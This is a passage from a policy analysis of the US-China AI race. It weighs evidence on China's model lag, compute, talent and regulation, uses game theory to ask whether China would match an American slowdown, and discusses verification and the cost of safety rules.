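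Stanford University's 2026 AI Index contradicts all of this. It described the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Part of the disagreement arises because Stanford's figure is a percentage and the lead is measured in months. A small percentage is compatible with a lead of half a year, since Kimi K2 Thinking was only 3.5% below GPT-5 Pro on Epoch's scale but still several months behind. But the Stanford report also found that the two countries' models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, which Epoch did not find. The leader on a single ranking can change within a day. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 reached first place on a public coding leaderboard within hours of its release, and David Sacks promptly cited it as a reason not to slow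 American developers with excessive regulation. An average over many tests is a better guide to general capability, and by that measure China is about half a year behind.

### Talent, electricity and data

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asks why so many people in Washington think China is catching up despite such figures. She thinks they suspect China of having six advantages that the tests miss, which she calls the "but China" bundle. Three are inputs to AI: talent, electricity and data. The others are commercialization, the use of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy. Qian argues that each either is badly supported or has little to do with the frontier.

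More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours. Business Today reports that researchers in China wrote 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, while the American count fell from 64 to 46. But Qian argues that researchers still mostly move to the United States. Of the Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87% were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American labs and have fewer chips for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

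Qian's figures are good evidence against the claim that China's top researchers are going home. They are weaker evidence about graduates who never left China, because everyone in the 2019 sample had already chosen America. But a shift in where graduates settle would take years to affect frontier AI, so Qian is probably right that it would matter little during a slowdown of a few months.

**Electricity.** China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. In 2025 it added over 540 gigawatts of capacity, about 80% of it solar and wind, according to Chan's testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). Qian objects that China has less electricity per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of the supply. The per-person objection is weak, since a data center needs a grid connection, not a high national average. Her better objection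 is that power is no use without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. Cheap power helps a little with the chip shortage, because Huawei can link many weaker chips into a strong system that uses more electricity. It would help far more if China solved its chip problem while American data centers were still waiting for power.

**Data.** One version of this claim is that mass surveillance and a closed internet give Chinese labs more training data. Qian answers that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, that apps such as WeChat block other companies' crawlers, and that labs in both countries therefore learn mostly from the same Western internet. Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate that the first stage of training, which uses raw data, will fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while later stages, which need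 specialized data, will rise from 5% to 55%. China's industry for producing specialized data is young.

A more persuasive version of the argument concerns factories. *Two Loops* (2026), by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that AI deployed across China's manufacturing base generates data that improves the next models, which are then deployed more widely. Export controls on chips do little to interrupt this. The commission has its own commitments, having recommended in 2024 a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Still, the mechanism is plausible, and Qian's point about web text does not address it. Robots and industrial software would presumably benefit first, and it is harder to see how sensor readings from a car plant would help a model write code.

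### Money and chips

Chinese labs are much further behind in money and chips than in the quality of their models.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | Less than a twentieth of that, disclosed | Business Today |
| Companies' spending plans, as of April 2026 | $650 billion in 2026 (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) | Over $53 billion over three years (Alibaba) | Chan |
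| Share of AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Bogaart and colleagues |

The investment figures exaggerate the difference because, according to the Stanford report, the Chinese total leaves out much state funding. One new national venture capital fund in China is worth $138 billion. But state money has not closed the gap in chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

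Nobody outside China knows exactly how much compute it has. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). Two writers reached that number separately, one by counting chips and the other by working back from what China's models would need, but they were confident only that it was within an order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has since estimated 4.6 million, and 8.8 million by 2027, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports. It also estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's capacity for training AI. Epoch's delivery shares imply a ratio nearer seven to one, but they measure where chips were delivered rather than each country's training capacity.

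China also depends on foreign sources for much of its AI compute. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad provide about a fifth of the country's compute and a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

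Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours say that, with so few chips, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind, twice the actual gap. Distillation accounts for part of the difference, but Chan also credits real inventions. Chinese labs rely heavily on designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and DeepSeek devised a more efficient way for a model to keep track of long documents. These inventions are probably the best evidence that China is a serious competitor, since its labs would be hard to stay ahead of if they ever had enough chips.

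### Downloads, customers and robots

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead" in capability and adoption. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, they have overtaken American ones in total downloads. About 70% of the modified models there now start from a Chinese one, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the Japanese company Rakuten developed what was then Japan's largest model partly with government money, and the model's configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3.

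Giving models away brings in little money. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Downloads reflect price as well as quality, and most of the top American models cannot be downloaded.

USCC is concerned less with revenue than with influence, and fears that the country with the most users will set the technical standards. That would be a real form of leadership, and China may already be ahead. But this fear is an odd reason to oppose most American restrictions, because American companies keep their best models closed for commercial reasons. Imposing or repealing a duty to publish safety plans would not change that. Chan proposes paying American labs to release open models, which would address the problem directly.

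China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and the Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American firms have the leading self-driving systems and some of the best robot software, but Chan expects them to have trouble matching China's production.

### What Chinese leaders say they want

China's official documents make clear that its government wants to lead in AI, most plainly in the 2030 goal of the State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan. Later documents are mostly about using the technology. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The five-year plan that began in 2026 gives priority to robots and calls for "extraordinary measures" to escape American chip controls. Xi Jinping, addressing the Politburo on AI in April 2025, asked for self-reliance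 in chips and software and for development focused on applications.

Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers are aiming for a general-purpose technology to speed up manufacturing, medicine, science and government, not for AGI. Osaji (2026) similarly argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing seeks dominance through cheap, open and exportable systems that many countries adopt. China's diplomacy fits this reading. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a world AI organization headquartered there. Xi encouraged open source in a speech that month, although Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that he also asked for "security and controllability".

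In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to general AI. But the Chinese term can mean either human-level AI or general-purpose systems such as chatbots, so the instruction is weak evidence of a plan to build superintelligence.

A government planning to race for superintelligence might keep quiet about it, so its behavior is better evidence than its speeches. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. If Chinese leaders believed that a few months would decide who controlled superintelligence, they would hardly have turned away the chips their labs needed most. They would probably also have stopped those labs from releasing their best models for anyone to download. Chip independence could, however, be preparation for a longer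 race, and Chan compares the chip program to the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that, by the same test, the United States is not consistently racing either, since it allows H200 sales to China.

In his book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that AI could at some point give whoever leads in it a permanent advantage, but denies that China is visibly trying to gain one.

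Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is stronger for the Chinese state than for Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's primary objective, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) counts Alibaba among the firms explicitly seeking superintelligence. DeepSeek also talks about AGI. Chinese developers have said that their models are speeding up their research, which is an early form of recursive self-improvement. By October 2025, NBC News was reporting that superintelligence had begun to come up in Chinese discussion. Some of this talk may be marketing, as it may be in California, but Americans did not invent it. A fairer version of the claim would be that some Chinese companies are racing for AGI, but there is little public evidence that the government is directing them to.

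### The missile gap

Americans have overestimated a rival before. In 1958, the year after Sputnik, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961 the agencies had satellite photographs, and they cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was ahead.

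The analysts had reasoned from what Soviet factories could build, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting. Qian finds much the same errors in the "but China" bundle, where people mistake "ambitions as achievements, resources as useful capabilities". In June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese lab Z.ai, boasted in reply that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. By November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on one widely used index, against 65 for the latest Fable.

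An error as large as the missile gap is unlikely for China's released models, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them, whereas no American could test a Soviet missile in 1960. China's stock of chips is a closer parallel, since the best estimates might be several times too high or too low.

Fears of a rival have not always been exaggerated. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, about four years before American intelligence had thought most likely. It later built missiles too, and by 1970 had about as many as the United States. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was a similar surprise.

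### Which version of the premise survives

China's frontier models have trailed American ones by about half a year on average since 2023. China has a fraction of the compute, and much of that comes from American chips. This contradicts the claim that China is about to win, at least for frontier models. Anyone who says China is winning at something else, such as downloads or robots, has to explain how restricting American frontier models would affect that contest.

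No one has shown that China as a whole is racing toward the same goal as the United States. Some Chinese companies are, but the government's plans and its handling of the H200 suggest that it has different priorities. That could change, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China might feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

China is a serious competitor, and that is enough to support the basic rivalry argument. A capable follower six months behind could take the lead if the leader stopped for long enough, whatever the follower wanted the technology for. But the most frightening versions, in which the loser can never recover, also assume that a Chinese lead would mean Chinese superintelligence, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

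## Whether China would hold back if the United States did

Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* quotes a Microsoft executive who told a Vox reporter in 2023 why American companies should not slow their AI research. The executive did not believe that Chinese institutions would "slow down simply because we decided we'd like to move more slowly". This is a plain version of the restraint premise. Because it predicts how one country will respond to another, a useful place to start is a simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

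### Two versions of the race

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country. In the last column, both countries' numbers are 2 lower if either or both race, because of the expected harm from accidents.

| United States | China | Payoffs without accidents (US, China) | Payoffs with accidents (US, China) |
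|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without accidents, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If it describes AI, the Microsoft executive is right about China, and the same reasoning applies to the United States.

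Once the payoffs include the harm from accidents, a country does better to hold back if the other does, getting 3 instead of the 2 it would get by racing alone. If the other country races, racing is still the better reply, because it gives −1 while holding back gives −2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will.

How sure it must be depends on the accident cost. Let *q* be the probability, in Washington's view, that China holds back, and let *c* be the accident cost. On average, holding back then gives the United States 3*q* − *c*(1 − *q*), and racing gives 3*q* + 1 − *c*. Holding back is better when

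*q* > 1/*c*.

If the harm from an accident is set at 2, holding back is worthwhile for the United States only if it thinks China is more likely than not to hold back too. At 10, a chance of just over one in ten is enough. At 1 or less, holding back isn't worthwhile even if the United States is certain that China will do the same.

The numbers are invented, and changing them can change the result. For example, if each racing country adds its own loss of 2 from accidents, then two racers get −3 each, and a country that holds back while the other races gets −2. Holding back is then the United States' best choice whatever China does. The model also assumes that each country chooses only once, but real governments choose repeatedly. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a country might therefore hold back now to keep its rival from racing later, if each can see what the other is doing.

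Whether China would hold back if the United States did depends on how dangerous each government thinks an AI race would be. If Washington fears accidents but Beijing doesn't, Beijing will race regardless, and Washington's best response is to race too. Americans who want China to hold back need to find out how dangerous Chinese leaders think AI is.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma can lead two governments into a race that neither wants, even if both fear accidents. If neither can tell the other's defensive steps from attempts to get ahead, *q* falls on both sides.

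Governments are likely to misread a rival's progress in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI capability like planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo argues that the most important factor could be a mere perception in Beijing or Washington that the other side is ahead. He warns that a government that believed its rival was close to AGI might consider attacking data centers or, in China's case, moving against Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips.

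Export controls on chips are the clearest example so far. American officials present them as protection against a dangerous rival, while Chinese officials see an attempt to hold their country down. Marina Zhang (2026) describes a paradox in which each coercive step undermines itself by giving the other side more reason to reduce its vulnerability. Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips fits that description.

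Triolo goes further and says that American policy has blocked any international safety regime, since no such regime can work without China. The controls surely make cooperation harder. But Beijing agreed to official talks on AI in 2026 while the controls were still in force, so cooperation is still possible.

### What China requires of AI companies

China has had binding national rules on AI for years. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes the approach as "small-incision" lawmaking, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each technology instead of one broad law. Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists rules in force on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see, and on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated images, sound and text. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the internet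 regulator. Since August 2023, they have also needed a security assessment before offering such a generative AI service to the public. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a label.

Much of this regulation is political control. The filing duty applies to services that could influence opinion or mobilize people, and the 2023 rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Labels help viewers recognize a fake video and also help censors trace it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says Chinese regulators still focus on information security and content, not on catastrophic misuse or AI that escapes human control. It also says China's leading labs generally treat safety as compliance, not as a research priority.

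The newest rules do more to protect users, which is safety in the ordinary consumer sense. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* describes three measures from July 2026, covering AI ethics, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and AI that imitates human company. China has also banned AI partners for minors (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

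China has mostly issued guidance on the most extreme dangers. Its AI Safety Governance Framework pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures and, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlights, calls for a national system of safety assessment. The second version added more than 30 measures, such as keeping the ability to restore an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A third version followed in September 2026. Legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law but no new legal requirements, as the newsletter AI Safety in China noted.

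In November 2026, 20 organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a voluntary pact on AI agents. They promised security and user protection, and also to speed up the use of agents in industry, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Officials are preparing standards that would cover AI from development to deployment and address loss of human control, but they have given no date, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026).

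China's closest measure to a limit on frontier AI is a draft export rule that two ministries published on October 16, 2026. It would ban exports of AI that is very good at hacking, escaping from a test environment or copying itself, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Companies would need a license to export other frontier models, including any with at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. The Commerce Ministry said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

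The draft rule would put some of China's commercial success at risk, because Chinese companies have won users abroad by giving their models away. But it would not stop anyone in China from training a model of any size, and it provides for automatic licenses for many open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Beijing has recently used the same list to gain leverage from technologies whose production it dominates, such as rare earth processing. So the rule could serve both safety and rivalry.

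### How Beijing loosens rules to compete

China can also soften its draft rules before they become law. In April 2023, the regulator proposed making companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data and retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The columnist Ezra Klein judged the draft "much more restrictive than anything the United States or Europe is imagining", and therefore doubted that there was a race at all. The final version, released in July, required companies only to take effective measures to improve their data, dropped the three-month deadline and a set of fines, and exempted research and products not offered to the Chinese public.

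In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reads the final rules as a signal to industry that the government wanted growth. She argues that they do little to protect the public, and that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones while raising the risk of accidents. In an earlier article, which Abiri cites, she argues that Beijing used even its crackdown on internet platforms to push large companies toward core technologies such as AI and driverless cars.

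This is good evidence that Beijing considers the competition when it writes rules, and it supports the premise to that extent. But the platform crackdown hurt some of China's most valuable companies. A government willing to do that would presumably slow its AI labs if it saw them as a threat to its own power.

Nonzero suggested in 2023 that China might come to favor limits on AI, out of fear that it could help small groups organize dissent or break into vital infrastructure. But the essay conceded that the same fear could lead Beijing to speed up AI research in government labs. Xi Jinping seems to hold both views. In January 2026, he compared AI to the steam engine and warned officials not to let it "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026).

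### Beijing's reply to Amodei

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that would eventually include China, and for continued limits on China's access to chips in the meantime. Beijing responded mostly to the chip limits. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that America sought technological hegemony. However, Amodei was writing as the head of a company, and President Trump had rejected his advice.

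Some Chinese researchers made more specific objections in *Global Times*. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute in the United States, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to the necessary compute.

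Lee's question is hard to answer. In the assurance game, a country holds back when it expects the other to do the same, but Amodei's plan would have China slow down while America kept its lead. A government that feared accidents might reject those terms, and one that meant to race regardless would reject them too. Beijing's reply is therefore weak evidence of which kind of government China has.

The essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, posted the same weekend is more informative. Chen called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But he described the danger as AI in the hands of "hostile forces", including foreign states that could use it to find security flaws and attack Chinese infrastructure. Unlike fear of accidents, fear of a rival's AI is a reason to catch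 up rather than slow down. Other Chinese officials do worry about accidents. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that same month that the country's AI regulator had flagged the risk of losing control of AI and of its use in biology.

China has its own version of the rivalry argument. A researcher quoted in Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* said that American blockades would "force Chinese companies to accelerate independent R&D". In *China's AI Strategy*, Di, a professor who often talks with government officials, proposes a "land-grabbing" approach to AI markets in other countries, at a loss if necessary. Several people told Asia Society that American chip limits make Chinese AI less safe, because labs have less compute for testing. These speakers use the rivalry to oppose American controls or to urge expansion abroad, while American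 speakers more often use it to oppose rules at home.

### What the talks of 2026 produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI more seriously each time. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the newly announced channels for dialogue would achieve. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) were more hopeful and thought the summit had made the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic.

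US and Chinese officials then discussed AI alongside trade in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in 2024.

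At the Washington summit that followed, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that they had not said which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

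At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, the two countries agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Joe Biden and Xi had said much the same about nuclear weapons in 2024. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi also wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A day later, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would be, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

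None of these agreements requires either country to slow its AI development. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs still needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The talks therefore have not tested whether China would hold back if the United States did. They may have made misunderstandings less likely, which matters in a security dilemma. Trump's promise of joint guardrails fits poorly with the belief that China would never accept a limit.

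Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged the US and Chinese governments to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development. It did not expect a treaty, but thought it would be more foolish to ignore the opportunity than to explore it.

### When rivals cheated and when they didn't

The Soviet biological weapons program is the best historical evidence that a rival might not hold back if the United States did. In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no system of inspections. Soon afterward, it secretly expanded its own program under cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military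 laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The West learned the extent of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

The case has worrying similarities to AI. Biological research has many peaceful uses, a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, and the United States, which kept its word, could not see that the Soviet Union had broken its own. The case also involved a security dilemma, because even a real, unilateral American halt did not persuade the Soviets that it had happened. Ken Alibek, once deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were hiding their program better.

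However, Nixon's decision may not have been a mistake. His advisers thought that biological weapons added little to the strength of a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States gave up little of military value. It would give up far more by halting frontier AI development.

In 1991, the Soviet Union matched American restraint on nuclear weapons. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from its surface ships, without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and the two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not done all it had promised. Gorbachev had his own reasons to agree, since the Soviet Union was breaking up and he wanted its scattered warheads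 under guard.

Neither case had inspections, so inspections cannot explain why the two turned out differently. A better explanation is that restraint suited Gorbachev in 1991 but not the Soviet leaders of the 1970s. By that reasoning, China would match an American slowdown if its leaders already had their own reasons to want one.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China's reasons for wanting AI agreements are bad. They expect American companies to obey any treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies broke it. They add that China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. The prediction of cheating is a serious objection to any agreement based on trust. But if China gains from a general slowdown, it also has a reason to accept one, and the dispute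 is then over whether anyone could catch it cheating.

### What verification would need

Dodge and Hochberg think verification is nearly impossible for AI. They write that the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no difference. This is a strong objection to agreements about how countries use AI. Under the Shenzhen agreement, for example, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a person or a program approved a strike. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

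A limit on training is easier to check, because inspectors could look for large collections of chips without knowing what the model is for. Each country would have to declare its data centers and account for its advanced chips. Inspectors would also need a way to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary use without stealing the model. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records. Existing chips would need new software for this, and both governments would have to let inspectors near some of their most closely guarded computers.

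It would be hard to verify that China was complying with a ban on training runs of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in its draft export rule. An Nvidia H100 chip in normal use performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so 30,000 of them would reach the limit in a little over three months. That is about 1% of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents in one estimate of China's total compute, and another estimate is more than 50% higher. Outside estimates are therefore far too imprecise to reveal a hidden cluster of that size. Inspectors would have to combine chip records with satellite images, electricity data and informants, and they would still miss progress that came from better methods instead of more compute.

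Dodge and Hochberg prefer strict export controls, including on chips "already in the wild". But they describe how poorly governments enforce the current controls, and enforcing strict ones would take much of the same record-keeping as a treaty. Export controls are easier to enforce for new chips, which can be stopped before they leave the factory rather than inspected inside China, but this doesn't help with the millions of chips that China already has.

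Verification can be imperfect as long as it raises *q* above 1/*c* in the assurance game, so a government that expects terrible accidents can accept a weaker system than one that expects minor ones. Verification also has to work quickly. If American inspectors could discover a violation within a month or two, the United States could resume training before it lost a six-month lead.

### Rules that need no Chinese counterpart

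Whether China would hold back matters most for a unilateral halt. If the United States stopped training frontier models and China continued, someone would still build the dangerous systems, and the United States would have given up its lead for much less safety than if both countries had stopped.

Ordinary domestic rules are different because most of their benefits go to the country that adopts them. A ban on AI partners for minors protects that country's children whatever other countries do. China adopted such a ban, and required labels and algorithm filings, without waiting for an American law.

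Some rules for frontier developers would also make Americans safer even if China did not adopt them. If Congress required companies to keep untested models off the internet, an accident at an American lab would be less likely. The rule would not protect Americans from an accident at a Chinese lab, but they would face that risk without the rule too. A mandatory wait of several weeks for outside testing is harder to judge. The testing would catch some failures in American models regardless of what China did, but each week of waiting might also take a week off the American lead.

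## How much of the American lead restrictions would cost

The rivalry argument assumes that restrictions would slow American developers enough to lose the lead. A mandatory one-week wait shortens the lead by a full week only if Chinese developers keep their pace, and they may slow down too, because they learn a good deal from American releases. Other restrictions raise developers' expenses more than they delay their work. Converting each restriction's effect into days or months of lead makes them easier to compare.

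### Reporting and testing rules

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much safety rules would reduce the American lead. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report any that could to the government.

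Alexander assumed that America has ten times as much compute as China and can therefore train a model ten times as big. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. He allowed $25 million for a company doing similar work at higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People who had worked at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs as an overall figure. Alexander added another 1% for outside audits and chips that reveal their location, the demands he expected next.

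Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If training costs 2% more, an American company that could have afforded a model 10 times as big as China's best can afford one about 10/1.02, or 9.8, times as big. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the lead shrinks by log(1.02)/log(10), or about 0.9%, which is between three and six days.

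This result depends more on the size of the training budget than on the tenfold advantage. Testing that costs $25 million is 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run but 2.5% of the cost of a $1 billion run. The lab employees' tenfold allowance would raise the 2.5% to 25%, and the loss would be five to ten weeks on the same conversion.

Alexander's method also treats delay as an expense. That is reasonable for publishing a document, or for tests that a company runs while doing other work, but not for a rule that makes a company wait a month, because the company can't shorten the wait by spending more.

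Alexander also considers what would happen if his estimate were ten times too low and ten such rules followed. If each added 10% to the original cost, training would cost twice as much and the same budget would buy half the compute. That would set America back four to seven months, which could be its whole lead. So the rivalry argument has some force against many expensive rules, but not much against the ones Alexander priced. He also thinks some safety rules could help America stay ahead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and one theft of the weights could set America back more than many years of paperwork would.

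### What Chinese developers gain from following

To estimate the effect of a slowdown, ChinaTalk started from the Institute for Progress's estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving 6.5 months, close to the lead analysts observe.

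The institute calibrated its distillation estimate partly on experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model, rather than simply subtracting one known number from another. But such evidence is scarce. War on the Rocks says that quantifying distillation's share of China's progress would be complex, and MTS Live's *America First*, which is sympathetic to the idea that slowing American models would slow Chinese ones, admits that the idea is speculation.

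ChinaTalk suspects that the true benefit of following is larger than 6.5 months, and calls it "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. A follower can buy the same training data a few months later for much less money. It can also copy methods that others have already tested, and knowing that something is possible helps. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

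Some Chinese companies probably depend on distillation more than others. Interconnected argues that China's large technology companies need distillation less than independent labs do because they have plenty of their own data. It also noted that Anthropic had not caught any of these large companies distilling its models. Anthropic has since attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, which weakens the argument somewhat, although a company can distill a rival's model without needing to.

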